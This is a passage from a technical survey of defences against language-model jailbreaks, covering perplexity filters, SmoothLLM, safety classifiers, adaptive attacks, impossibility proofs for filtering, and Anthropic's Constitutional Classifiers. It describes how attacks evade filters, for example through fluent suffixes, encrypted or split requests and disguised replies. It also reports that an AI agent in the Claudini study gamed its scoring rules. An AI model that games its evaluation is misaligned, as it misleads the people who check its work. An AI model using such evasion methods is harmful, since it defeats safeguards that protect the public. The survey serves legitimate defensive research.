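and the perplexity is only about 18.6, which is unremarkable. A filter should therefore score short windows as well as the whole prompt. A ten-token window containing all four odd tokens has a perplexity of about 120. If the filter cuts the prompt into separate blocks and a boundary happens to split the odd tokens two and two, each block scores only about 35, so overlapping windows are safer.

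### Two tests of the filter

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GCG to generate 1,407 prompts and measured their perplexity with GPT-2, a small, older model. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000, and all scored above 200 except a few in which GCG had not changed its placeholder text.

The difficulty was that some of the roughly 175,000 ordinary prompts Alon and Kamfonas collected had a perplexity ten times that of the attacks. These were often single words or short phrases, and many contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. But a GCG prompt is fairly long, because it consists of a full request plus a suffix, so they trained a small classifier on perplexity and length. It caught 355 of the 359 GCG prompts in the test set, and the reported scores imply about one false alarm among roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts. That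 is an excellent result, but the ordinary test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, and live traffic would be more varied.

The same classifier caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set. Their perplexity was similar to that of normal text.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a perplexity filter on five open-weight models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench, the set of harmful requests published with GCG. The filter therefore let all of these plain requests through by design, since it was meant to detect strange text rather than harmful text. At most 1% of GCG prompts passed the whole-prompt version on any model, and none passed the windowed version.

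The filters also flagged many harmless instructions, on average 6.3% for the whole-prompt version and 8.9% for the windowed one, with a worst case of 16%. AdvBench requests are mostly short sentences in fluent English, so the threshold was probably too low for the range of things people type. Jain and colleagues thought rejecting so many users would be untenable, but saw value in sending flagged prompts to a second check or using the flags to find persistent attackers.

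Jain and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which GCG optimised for low perplexity as well as an affirmative response from the model. The resulting strings nearly always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one, and the attack soon became less effective. They attributed this to the weak text optimisers of the time and left open whether the filter would work against better ones.

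### Breaking the string instead of detecting it

GCG suffixes are also fragile. Robey and colleagues found in *SmoothLLM* (2023) that altering 10% of a suffix's characters could reduce the attack success rate to below 1%. A language model can understand an ordinary sentence with a few typing errors, but a suffix depends on its exact tokens, and changing one character can change several of them.

SmoothLLM, the defence they built on this, makes several copies of each prompt and randomly alters characters in every copy. The model answers all of them, a check decides which answers look jailbroken, and the majority determines the outcome. Let α be the chance that the alterations to one copy break the attack. With N copies, the chance that the defence works is

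Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the defence works 99.4% of the time. With α = 0.2 it works only 3.3% of the time. Voting makes a good chance better and a poor chance worse, so everything depends on the attack being fragile.

It also takes a lot of computation, because the model has to answer N times. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) adds that character changes worsen the model's ordinary performance, and proposes paraphrasing the copies instead.

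*Behind the Tip of Efficiency* (Yi, Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested SmoothLLM on four small models. SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate from 20–80% to 2–20%. Llama Guard 3, which classifies prompts by their meaning, cut it to zero. This is unsurprising because a GCG prompt still contains the harmful request in plain words.

Evidence on whether SmoothLLM stops fluent jailbreaks is mixed. In the same test, it reduced the success rate of DeepInception, an attack that nests the request inside layers of fiction, to 10% or less on every model. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) found no such benefit in tests of 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources, on six larger open-weight models. The average success rate was 13.3% without a defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 16.0% with paraphrasing. One explanation is that larger models can still follow a long story full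 of typing errors, while very small ones cannot.

Pratap and colleagues also report that SmoothLLM made one model, Phi-4, less safe, raising its attack success rate from 24% to 38%. The increase may be due to chance, because Phi-4's rate fell to 11% behind a perplexity filter that flagged nothing. The measurements evidently vary by more than ten points for reasons unrelated to the defence. Four of the six models refused every prompt when undefended, so the averages mostly reflect the other two.

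### Fluent text from automated search

Alon and Kamfonas had noted that their method would not help against attacks with the same perplexity as human text. Two papers presented such attacks within weeks, both under the name AutoDAN. Liu and colleagues' *AutoDAN* (2023) starts from handwritten jailbreaks and uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the prompts and keeps the most successful. Zhu and colleagues' *AutoDAN* (2023) uses gradients, as GCG does, but also favours readable text. Its search starts from scratch, but it found tricks that people had already discovered by hand, such as fictional scenarios and requests to answer in another language.

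*Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025) directly compares the perplexities of plain and jailbreak prompts. Plain AdvBench requests ranged from about 6 to 320, and AutoDAN prompts from 12 to 270. Most GCG prompts were above 6,000. No threshold on whole-prompt perplexity could catch the AutoDAN prompts without also flagging a large share of plain requests.

Liu and colleagues were too strong in calling AutoDAN immune to the perplexity defence, because a prompt can be fluent on average and still contain a strange passage. In *LatentBreak* (2025), a filter that scored each prompt by its highest-perplexity short window reduced both GCG and AutoDAN to almost no successes, while a newer method that kept the whole prompt meaningful still succeeded often. Pratap and colleagues' windowed filter flagged none of the 100 human-readable jailbreaks in their collection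 at any of five thresholds.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, collected 1,012 attacks from five suffix methods, including GCG and both kinds of AutoDAN. To make detection hard, they chose 1,012 harmless prompts whose perplexity had a similar spread to that of the more fluent attacks. Whole-prompt perplexity separated the two groups no better than chance.

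Their own detector uses entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, whichever token actually follows. They noticed that optimised suffixes often raise this uncertainty and keep it raised. The detector compares the entropy at each user token with the typical level in the deployer's system prompt and expresses the difference as a standardised score Zₜ. It then keeps a running total,

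Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ),

and gives an alarm when the total passes a threshold. A brief spike soon fades from the total, but a lasting rise accumulates.

On Llama-2-7B the detector had an F1 score of 0.82, against 0.74 for the best windowed perplexity filter. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and its maximum is 1. A score of 0.82 is too low for a filter that blocks users by itself. Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest using the detector to decide which prompts need a slower classifier. In a simulation with mostly harmless traffic, this avoided 17% to 22% of the classifier's runs. None of the five attack methods was designed to keep entropy low, so an attacker who knew about the detector might evade it more often.

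### Attack algorithms designed by AI agents

By 2026, AI agents could improve the optimisers themselves. *Claudini* (2026) gave agents such as Claude Opus 4.6 a library of more than 30 published attack algorithms and a program that scored new ones. The agents proposed an algorithm, wrote the code, checked the score and tried again, largely without human help. The suffixes were then generated by these algorithms rather than written by the agents.

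One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that deployers can use as a safety filter. The attack succeeds if the filter classes a harmful message as safe. The agents' best algorithm succeeded on 80% of 40 requests they had not seen, all about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with 48% for the best published algorithm. The other target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The agents' best algorithms succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best existing method after automated tuning.

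The agents had developed the algorithms for the second test on smaller, unrelated models. The algorithms carried over to Meta-SecAlign, which is a different kind of transfer from the one Zou and colleagues found. They still needed Meta-SecAlign's gradients to produce a working suffix, so the result does not show that the suffixes would work on a closed model.

Most of the progress came from combining and tuning published ideas. Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse when it started with GCG alone, even with internet access. In one run it stopped finding real improvements and began to exploit the scoring rules, for example by making the suffix longer than allowed. These exploits didn't help on new requests. *Claudini* nonetheless treats the results as a lower bound on what agents can do, and argues that every new defence should have to withstand such attacks.

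The agents' score depended only on how well a suffix forced the chosen output, not on readability, so their suffixes are probably as conspicuous to a perplexity filter as GCG's. But Jain and colleagues' adaptive attack failed because the optimiser could not find suffixes that were both effective and low in perplexity, and optimisers have improved a great deal since. Their 2023 result is therefore no longer good evidence that a windowed filter would withstand an attacker who is trying to evade it.

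Jain and colleagues also pointed out that anyone with full access to a model could fine-tune away its safeguards and would not need a suffix. An optimised prompt is therefore most useful against someone else's service. There, the prompt contains evidence of the attack, whatever access the attacker used to write it. The evidence is either a string of improbable tokens or, in a fluent attack, a request whose meaning a classifier can judge.

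## Ten published attacks tested against safety filters

Perplexity filters detect only unusual text, but most deployers use filters that classify text by its meaning. Xin and colleagues ran the most direct test of how well these filters catch published jailbreaks. They sent ten attacks to seven models, applied six filters to the prompts and replies, and found that nearly every attack could be detected by at least one filter. This is a useful correction to papers that report success rates above 90% against a model with no filters. But one of the six filters also flagged every harmless request, and the attackers in the main test did not try to evade the filters.

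### The prompts, attacks and models

The team merged five collections of harmful requests and removed overlapping ones, which left 417 requests in ten categories such as physical harm, fraud and malware. It paired each one with a harmless request on the same topic. For example, it paired a request for bomb-making instructions with one about the history of bomb technology. These pairs are hard for any filter that reacts to alarming words. The false positive rates therefore apply to harmless questions about sensitive subjects, and should be lower on everyday traffic.

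Six of the ten attacks appeared earlier in this report: PAIR, TAP, Crescendo, DeepInception, LLM-Adaptive and Liu and colleagues' version of AutoDAN. Of the other four, AdvPrompter uses a language model trained to write readable suffixes, and ReNeLLM rewords a request and places it inside a task such as filling in a table. DrAttack splits the request into fragments for the target model to reassemble. CodeChameleon encrypts the request and includes the function that decrypts it.

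The targets were five open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters, plus GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. All seven are now old. The team ran Crescendo only on the two GPT models, and did not run AutoDAN on them because it needs access to a model's internals. GPT-4 judged whether each reply fulfilled the harmful request.

### How each filter decides

Two of the filters look for forbidden subjects. Llama Guard is a language model that Meta fine-tuned to label text safe or unsafe and to sort unsafe text into categories of harm, such as violence or self-harm. It classifies prompts and replies as separate tasks, since a question about a weapon is less serious than instructions for making one. OpenAI's moderation API also classifies text by subject. OpenAI trained it partly on real traffic and added synthetic examples of rare kinds of harm.

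Prompt Guard, also from Meta, detects signs of an attack rather than a harmful subject. It is a small classifier that estimates the probabilities that a text is benign, a prompt injection or a jailbreak. Xin and colleagues added the last two probabilities and flagged a text if the sum was at least 0.99. *InjecGuard* (2024) reports that many filters of this kind reject harmless sentences because they contain words like "ignore" or "cancel", which often appear in attacks. The InjecGuard classifier, which is similar to Prompt Guard, was trained to rely less on such words.

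GradSafe works quite differently. Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *GradSafe*, pair the prompt with a compliant reply such as "Sure" and compute how the model's weights would have to change to make that reply more likely. They noticed that these gradients point in similar directions for jailbreak prompts, at least for certain weights that matter for safety, and in other directions for harmless ones. The filter measures the similarity with the cosine of the angle between two gradients a and b,

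cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Xin and colleagues used Llama-2 to compute the gradients and flagged any prompt that scored above 0.25. GradSafe can only check prompts, because it tests whether a prompt pushes the model towards compliance.

The last filter was OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which had no special training as a filter. The team showed it a text and asked whether the text described harmful behaviour. It could reason before answering, which made it slower than most of the other filters.

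### What the filters caught

The table below shows how Llama Guard performed when it checked both the prompts sent to Vicuna-7B and the replies. Vicuna had little resistance without a filter, so most of the attacks had success rates that a filter could lower. The last column multiplies the two miss rates to give the share of attempts that would pass both checks if Llama Guard's mistakes on prompts and on replies were independent.

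| Attack | Success without a filter | Prompts flagged | Replies flagged | Passed both checks | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 88% | 76% | 83% | 9% | 4% |
| PAIR | 73% | 82% | 79% | 8% | 4% |
| TAP | 88% | 84% | 70% | 10% | 5% |
| LLM-Adaptive | 98% | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| DrAttack | 64% | 59% | 55% | 26% | 18% |
| CodeChameleon | 12% | 35% | 43% | 45% | 37% |
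| DeepInception | 62% | 87% | 53% | 9% | 6% |
| ReNeLLM | 85% | 86% | 95% | 5% | 1% |
| AdvPrompter | 49% | 93% | 51% | 6% | 3% |

Llama Guard let through 10% or less of the attempts for seven of the nine attacks. The moderation API was weaker, letting through 21% to 38% for seven of the nine, 81% for CodeChameleon and none for LLM-Adaptive. Of the usable filters, o3 was the strongest and let through at most 9% of the attempts for any attack on any of the seven models.

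CodeChameleon had high pass rates, but it got a harmful answer from Vicuna only 12% of the time even without a filter, so most of the attempts that passed had failed anyway. Pass rates were also often higher for the two Llama models, which resisted most attacks well. Xin and colleagues suggest that the prompts and replies are stealthier when an attack on these models succeeds. A simpler explanation is that the Llama models refused more often, since refusals also raise the pass rate.

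A more informative measure counts only the attempts that meet all three conditions for a jailbreak of the whole pipeline. TAP's success rate on Mistral-7B was 98% with no filter. It fell to 53% behind InjecGuard, 27% behind the moderation API, 11% behind GradSafe, 8% behind Llama Guard and 1% behind o3. Evaluating the model alone would have overstated the attacker's chances against a service that used Llama Guard by a factor of about 12.

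Crescendo was also surprisingly easy to detect for an attack made up of harmless-looking messages. Llama Guard let through only 4% of the attempts on GPT-4o. Xin and colleagues attribute this to the harmful reply at the end, which remains detectable, but Llama Guard flagged only 11% of the replies, compared with 95% of the prompts. A filter could get such a result by reading the conversation so far, or at least the last and most explicit message. The result is little evidence of how well a filter could stop the conversation at an early turn.

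Some of the published numbers are wrong. For ReNeLLM on GPT-4 Turbo, Llama Guard reportedly flagged 92% of the prompts, so at most 8% of the attempts could have passed both checks, but the published figure is 21%. Several other entries are impossible for the same reason. The large differences between filters are too consistent to result from these errors, but differences of a few percentage points mean little.

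### A filter that flags everything

Prompt Guard flagged 97% or more of the prompts for almost every attack, but the results for requests with no jailbreak attached, given in the next table, show why this is not an achievement. The table also gives the average time each filter took per sample in a separate measurement on Crescendo attacks.

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Matched harmless requests flagged | Time per sample |
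|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation API | 77% | 5% | 0.46 seconds |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0.03 seconds |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 0.22 seconds |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.03 seconds |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 41 seconds |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 7.2 seconds |

Prompt Guard flagged every harmless request, so a service that used it could not answer anyone. A program that blocked every message would score just as well against jailbreaks. The claim that at least one filter detects nearly every attack is therefore trivially true if Prompt Guard is included. The claim still holds without Prompt Guard because of o3's results.

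The cause may be how the team combined Prompt Guard's labels. According to Microsoft's *Prompt Guard 86M*, a catalogue entry for the model, the injection label is meant for text from third parties, such as web pages, while the jailbreak label is meant for users' messages as well. An instruction hidden in a web page is suspicious, but users give instructions all the time, so a filter that treats both labels as harmful will probably flag ordinary requests. Meta's *Prompt Guard* describes a second version that drops the injection label and classifies text as either benign or malicious.

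A later test supports this explanation. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) measured the quality of models' answers to normal requests with and without a 2025 release of Prompt Guard. The filter lowered quality by less than 1%, so it can't have blocked many of these requests. This release no longer flagged everything, and it reduced the success of five representative attacks by only 54%.

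The other filters made more understandable mistakes. Some flagged a request for a poem about the Holocaust and a question about how people remotely access cash machines. Physical harm was the largest category of false positives, at 14%, followed by privacy at 12%. The wrongly flagged requests tended to contain words such as "bomb" or "suicide", even though these filters are language models that do far more than match keywords. InjecGuard, by contrast, missed more than half of the plain harmful requests because it looks for injected instructions, which plain requests don't contain.

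The published false positive rates are also uncertain. Xin and colleagues report 12% for GradSafe in one place, while a chart of what appears to be the same test implies about 2%. Both show that Prompt Guard flagged everything.

Even Llama Guard's 6% would be a problem on a live service, where harmful requests are rare. Half of the requests in this test were harmful, so 94% of Llama Guard's flags were correct. With the same error rates but only one harmful request in a thousand, fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. That share would be higher on a general chat service, where most harmless messages don't involve sensitive topics, but it might not be on a service for toxicologists or security researchers.

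Xin and colleagues estimate that using o3 as a filter costs about $9,600 per million samples. They recommend Llama Guard or the moderation API for routine use and o3 where accuracy matters more than cost. GradSafe took 41 seconds per sample, which is too slow for live chat.

### Two checks that make the same mistakes

Two checks may not be much safer than one, because both can miss the same attacks. If each misses 10% of attacks, the two together will miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent. The mistakes were far from independent in the results for AutoDAN on Llama-2-7B.

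Llama Guard flagged 65% of the prompts and 28% of the replies, so it missed 35% and 72%. Independent mistakes would let through 0.35 × 0.72, or about 25% of the attempts. In general,

P(both miss) = P(prompt missed) × P(reply missed) + c,

where c is the covariance of the two kinds of miss. It is zero if they are independent and positive if they tend to happen on the same attempts. The actual pass rate was 35%, so c was about 0.10. It could not have been any higher, because no more attempts can pass both checks than pass the first. To within rounding, every reply that Llama Guard flagged came from a prompt it had already flagged, and the output check caught nothing that the input check had missed.

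The danger is smaller than this example suggests. AutoDAN succeeded on Llama-2-7B only 17% of the time, so at least half of the attempts that passed both checks failed to get a harmful answer. If the prompts Llama Guard missed mostly led to refusals, the output check usually had no harmful answer to detect.

The results for TAP on Mistral-7B give a fairer picture because they can be restricted to successful attacks. Out of every 100 attempts, 98 succeeded. Among those 98, Llama Guard missed the prompt in 12 and the reply in about 29. If the two checks made mistakes independently, about four attacks would have passed both, but eight did. The output check still helped, catching a third of the successful attacks that had passed the input check, but this was only about half the share that independence would predict. The first table shows the same pattern for every attack on Vicuna except LLM-Adaptive,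 which Llama Guard caught completely.

The mistakes probably coincide because the same model judges both the request and the reply. If a story hides the subject of a request well enough to get past Llama Guard, the reply will often continue the story.

Combining different filters helps, but less than one might hope. When Luo and Han ran Llama Guard on the replies of two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, it cut the success of the five attacks by 67% on average. Another filter, WildGuard, cut it by 71%. Together, the two filters cut it by 84%, compared with the roughly 90% expected if their mistakes were independent. Adding a third filter raised the reduction to 87%, and a fourth raised it to 88%.

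Luo and Han got the best results by placing defences at several points in the pipeline. Their strongest combination had two input filters, a step that modified the prompt, and three output filters. It reduced attack success by 97%, but it also lowered answer quality by 9% and added about two seconds to each reply. On two newer small models, it cut attack success by 100% (GPT-5.4 mini) and 96% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). But it rejected about 8% of 250 harmless prompts chosen because they resembled harmful ones, and neither model had rejected any of these on its own.

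### Attackers who know about the filter

The main objection to both studies is that the attacks were not adapted to the filters. Xin and colleagues used published attacks designed to jailbreak a model by itself. Luo and Han chose theirs by how well they worked on undefended models, and acknowledge that this may have left out attacks aimed at particular defences. The filters may therefore do worse against attackers who know about them and try to evade them.

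In a small test, Xin and colleagues changed TAP so that it kept searching until the reply also passed the moderation API. With that filter in place, the success rate on Mistral-7B rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, not far below the 97.6% TAP achieved without a filter. They conclude that filters still make jailbreaking take meaningfully more effort, but the increase was small, from an average of 2.0 search rounds to 3.4. The test covered only one filter, which was among the weaker ones, so it doesn't show how o3 or Llama Guard would have performed.

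In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Four of the defences were filters, but the team tested these against prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well filters like Llama Guard stop jailbreaks.

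The two teams also disagree about what a defence has to do. Nasr and colleagues borrow their standard from computer security, where a defence counts as robust only if it withstands an attacker who knows how it works and has plenty of computing power. They deliberately did not measure how much effort each attack took. Xin and colleagues focus on that effort, which matters a great deal to a deployer who can suspend accounts. Neither study measured how many attempts an adaptive attacker could make on a live service before someone noticed. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of defence because filters stop unsophisticated attackers and are easy to install.

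### A proof that some prompts cannot be filtered

A successful adaptive attack shows only that one filter failed, and the filter's developer can still try to build a better one. Theorists have asked whether any filter can be good enough.

CodeChameleon prompts contain an encrypted request and the means to decode it. The moderation API flagged between 1% and 10% of these prompts, depending on the target model, while o3, which can work out the encrypted request, flagged at least 97%. An attacker could try to defeat a stronger filter with a code that takes longer to break. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a proof.

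The proof depends on three main assumptions. The filter runs much faster than the model and cannot see the model's weights during use, although its developers may have queried the model while training the filter. The filter must also accept nearly all prompts from some harmless source that produces a wide variety of them. Finally, the proof needs time-lock puzzles, which are problems that are quick to set but take a long, fixed amount of calculation to solve, however many computers work on them at once.

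The standard puzzle asks for the remainder when a huge power of a number r is divided by n:

r^(2ᵗ) mod n, where n = p × q and p and q are large primes.

Anyone can find the answer by squaring r and taking the remainder on division by n, t times in a row. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so extra computers don't help. But the setter, who chose p and q, can first reduce the exponent 2ᵗ to its remainder on division by (p − 1)(q − 1). Take r = 2, t = 10 and n = 7 × 11 = 77. The setter divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16. Everyone else has to square ten times to get 16. With realistic numbers, t could be in the billions and the setter's shortcut would still be quick.

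The proof then proceeds as follows.

1. The attacker sets a puzzle and uses its answer as the key to encrypt a harmful request. To anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, the puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits.
2. The attacker hides these digits in ordinary prose. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose among likely next words. The attacker uses the digits instead, so that where two words are equally likely, a 0 selects one and a 1 selects the other. The resulting prompt is as natural as any other text from the harmless source.
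3. The target model reverses this process to recover the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.
4. The filter has too little time to solve the puzzle. If it could nevertheless tell these prompts from harmless ones, it could also tell the digits from random ones, which contradicts the assumption about the puzzle. It therefore has to accept the attacker's prompts about as often as it accepts harmless ones.

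Better training would not help the filter, because the prompts differ only in something it doesn't have time to compute. Rewriting prompts instead of blocking them may not help either. Ball and colleagues show that a hidden request can survive the rewriting if a watermark hidden in a text would survive it.

The third step is the weak point, because no ordinary chatbot checks each prompt for hidden digits and then performs a billion squarings. The theorem shows that a model with this behaviour can exist, and Ball and colleagues admit that theirs is contrived. They argue that contrived weaknesses have mattered before. In 2016, someone used a flaw that had looked purely theoretical to steal more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. The comparison is loose, because that flaw was already present in working software, whereas someone would have to build this one into a model.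 A deployer therefore has more reason to worry about it when using a model from a developer it doesn't trust. In other versions of the proof, where the model shares a secret key with the attacker or has its own public key, the filter fails even if it has far more computing time than the model.

The assumption about speed is also disputable. Ball and colleagues argue that a filter as powerful as the model would make the model redundant, because people could use the filter instead, and that someone would have to make the filter itself safe. But deployers sometimes use one large model to check another, as Xin and colleagues did with o3. Classifying a text is a narrower job than answering every kind of question, so a capable filter isn't necessarily a substitute for the model.

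### Limits on checking the reply

The attacker's hidden prompt may still lead to a reply in plain words, which an output filter could catch. Ball and colleagues show separately that some model could produce harmful replies that no efficient filter can tell from safe ones, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. This result assumes that neither the model nor the filter can directly look up how harmful a text is. They note that if harm is easy to recognise, a filter is easy to build. The result is therefore more relevant to a business plan with hidden discriminatory effects than to instructions for making explosives.

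Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, had earlier found a simpler limit that doesn't depend on puzzles. They assume that the model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code the user describes, and that a forbidden text stays forbidden when it is in a code the user can read. Suppose that the detective-novel chatbot's output filter allows "The weather is lovely" and blocks "The gardener did it". The reader could describe a code that turns the second sentence into the first. A filter that sees only the output can't distinguish an ordinary remark about the weather from the coded spoiler. To be safe it would have to block that sentence, and the same argument applies to every other sentence, so the filter must allow everything or nothing.

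This argument fails if the filter can also read the prompt, where the user set out the code. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result doesn't cover such filters, which include the exchange classifiers in the next section. They expect the problem to remain difficult, because the user could describe the code as a computer program, and no general method can predict what every program will do. That limit is a theorem about idealised computers with unlimited memory, but predicting what programs will do on real computers is still difficult in practice, as it is for antivirus software.

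Their other argument applies even to a filter that never makes a mistake. A user can ask for harmless parts of a harmful answer in separate conversations and combine them afterwards, and a filter that sees one part at a time correctly allows each of them. The reader might ask in one conversation who was in the house on the night of the murder, in another who had a key to the greenhouse, and in a third who stood to inherit. None of the answers gives away the ending, but only the gardener fits all three. Glukhov and colleagues' examples are malicious programs whose separate functions all have legitimate uses. They write the harmful text as w = S(e₁, …, eₙ), where the e's are the harmless parts and S is the structure that connects them.

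However, the attacker has to know S, which limits the method. Someone could ask a chatbot for every letter of a forbidden document, but would already need the document to know which letters to ask for. The method is most useful to people who understand the overall plan and lack only some of the components. Glukhov and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which the model knows the whole text and reveals it one bit at a time by choosing between two permitted replies. A 500-character text at eight bits per character would take 4,000 conversations, which a deployer that monitors accounts should be able to notice.

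These proofs show that a filter that is much faster than the model and has no access to its internals can't be guaranteed to block every harmful prompt to every possible model while still accepting harmless ones. They also show that a filter that checks each conversation separately can't stop people from combining answers from different conversations. The proofs don't establish how often these filters will fail with an ordinary model and a typical attacker, so they are compatible with the high detection rates that Xin and colleagues measured.

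They also leave several defences open. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety has to come from inside the model. Their theorem about fast prompt filters does not cover a check that reads the model's activations or one that has as much computing power as the model. Glukhov and colleagues would treat misuse as a security problem, limiting who can use a model and what it can do for them, and monitoring users over time. They also consider a service that accepts only prompts from an approved list. A deployer could in principle check every combination of prompt and reply, but the language model would then be little more than a large lookup table.

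## Classifiers that watch a live service

A filter on a live service has to stop attacks without refusing many ordinary requests or adding much to the cost of a reply. Anthropic has described two generations of such filters, called Constitutional Classifiers. Both cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2025 generation checked prompts and replies separately. The next one, from January 2026, checks them together and also reads the model's activations, so two of the impossibility results in the previous section don't apply to it.

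### Training a filter from written rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. For example, the rules for chemical weapons permit explanations of school chemistry but forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. The team used language models to turn the rules into training data.

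1. A model without safety training writes requests on each permitted and forbidden topic, and then answers them.
2. Another model discards any accidental refusals.
3. The team translates and paraphrases the examples and applies known jailbreak techniques to them, so that the data include disguised requests.
4. A model prompted with descriptions of known jailbreaks writes new attacks.

The team then added ordinary harmless text and fine-tuned versions of Claude on the combined data. The permitted topics matter because a classifier whose only chemistry examples were harmful would tend to flag the whole subject. If a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new data.

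The input classifier reads the prompt. Its training also taught it to block prompts that try to set up a code for the reply. The output classifier reads the reply while the model is writing it, and after each token it estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the service cuts the reply off. It can't resume a reply it has stopped, so the estimate that counts is the highest one so far:

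p = max(σ(z₁), …, σ(zₜ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here zₜ is the classifier's raw score at token t, and σ converts it to a probability. Training on the maximum alone can be unstable, because each example corrects the classifier at only one token. The team therefore began by training on each token's own score and gradually shifted to the maximum.

### Results of the first generation

Sharma and colleagues reported two main results, but for different versions of the system.

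Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten questions, each with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give. Participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours and submitted 113 reports, none of which met that standard. One had seemed to, but only because a software fault let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the response. Many of the best attempts exploited the scoring, either with milder versions of the questions or with very long answers that happened to include the expected details.

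The prototype was also unusable, since it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service.

The team then built a practical version for chemical weapons and tested it with automated attacks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that jailbreak success fell from 86% to 4.4%. The filters raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The refusal figure is based on 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

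Nobody in that study attacked the practical version by hand, so the study doesn't show that one system could withstand determined attackers without disrupting ordinary users. Anthropic later reported that its bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues counted none, so the jailbreak presumably came from a later round.

The filters reduced successful attacks much more than safety training did. On a sample of the human red-teamers' prompts, attacks succeeded 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding the input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it further to 0.5%. The rates were low even without filters, probably because the red-teamers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the prototype.

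Sharma and colleagues also tried to estimate how much partial success helps an attacker. Their best red-teamer got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If a weapons project had ten steps and an attacker had a 60% chance of getting the necessary detail for each, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The team's own model, which they call illustrative, also gives some credit for partial answers. It assumes the steps are independent and equally hard, but in the test more than 30 reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest. An attacker with some expertise could also fill gaps that would stop a novice.

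### Split requests and disguised replies

Further testing exposed two weaknesses, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls reconstruction and output obfuscation. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker splits the request into pieces that look harmless to the input classifier, which the model then reassembles. In output obfuscation, the attacker gets the model to disguise its reply, sometimes so thoroughly that nobody could understand it without the prompt. This is a practical form of the coded spoiler in the previous section, which no filter could recognise from the output alone.

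Disguise makes the answers an attacker gets less accurate, because the model has to disguise its reply and answer the question at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect for two attacks that combined split requests with disguised replies. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other.

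The loss is greater than it looks, because guessing among the four options for each question would score 25%. The more damaging attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the milder one removed about half. A filter that forces attackers to use such methods therefore provides some protection even when they get past it, especially against novices, who can't tell which answers are wrong.

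But attackers don't always have to accept this loss in performance. Cunningham and colleagues took the gap between the two attacks as a sign that someone could probably find a disguise that reduces performance less. The jailbreak OpenAI used in its own cybersecurity tests of GPT-5.6 hardly reduced the model's performance.

### Reading the prompt and the reply together

Anthropic addressed both weaknesses with an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with its prompt. The classifier first checks the prompt alone. Once the model begins to reply, the classifier checks the prompt and the reply so far with each new batch of tokens. It can reuse its earlier computations, so it doesn't have to start again each time.

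A request split into pieces often becomes recognisable when the model starts to reassemble it, and a disguised reply is easier to recognise next to the instructions for disguising it. The existing input classifier worked well on whole exchanges, so the team didn't need to train a new one.

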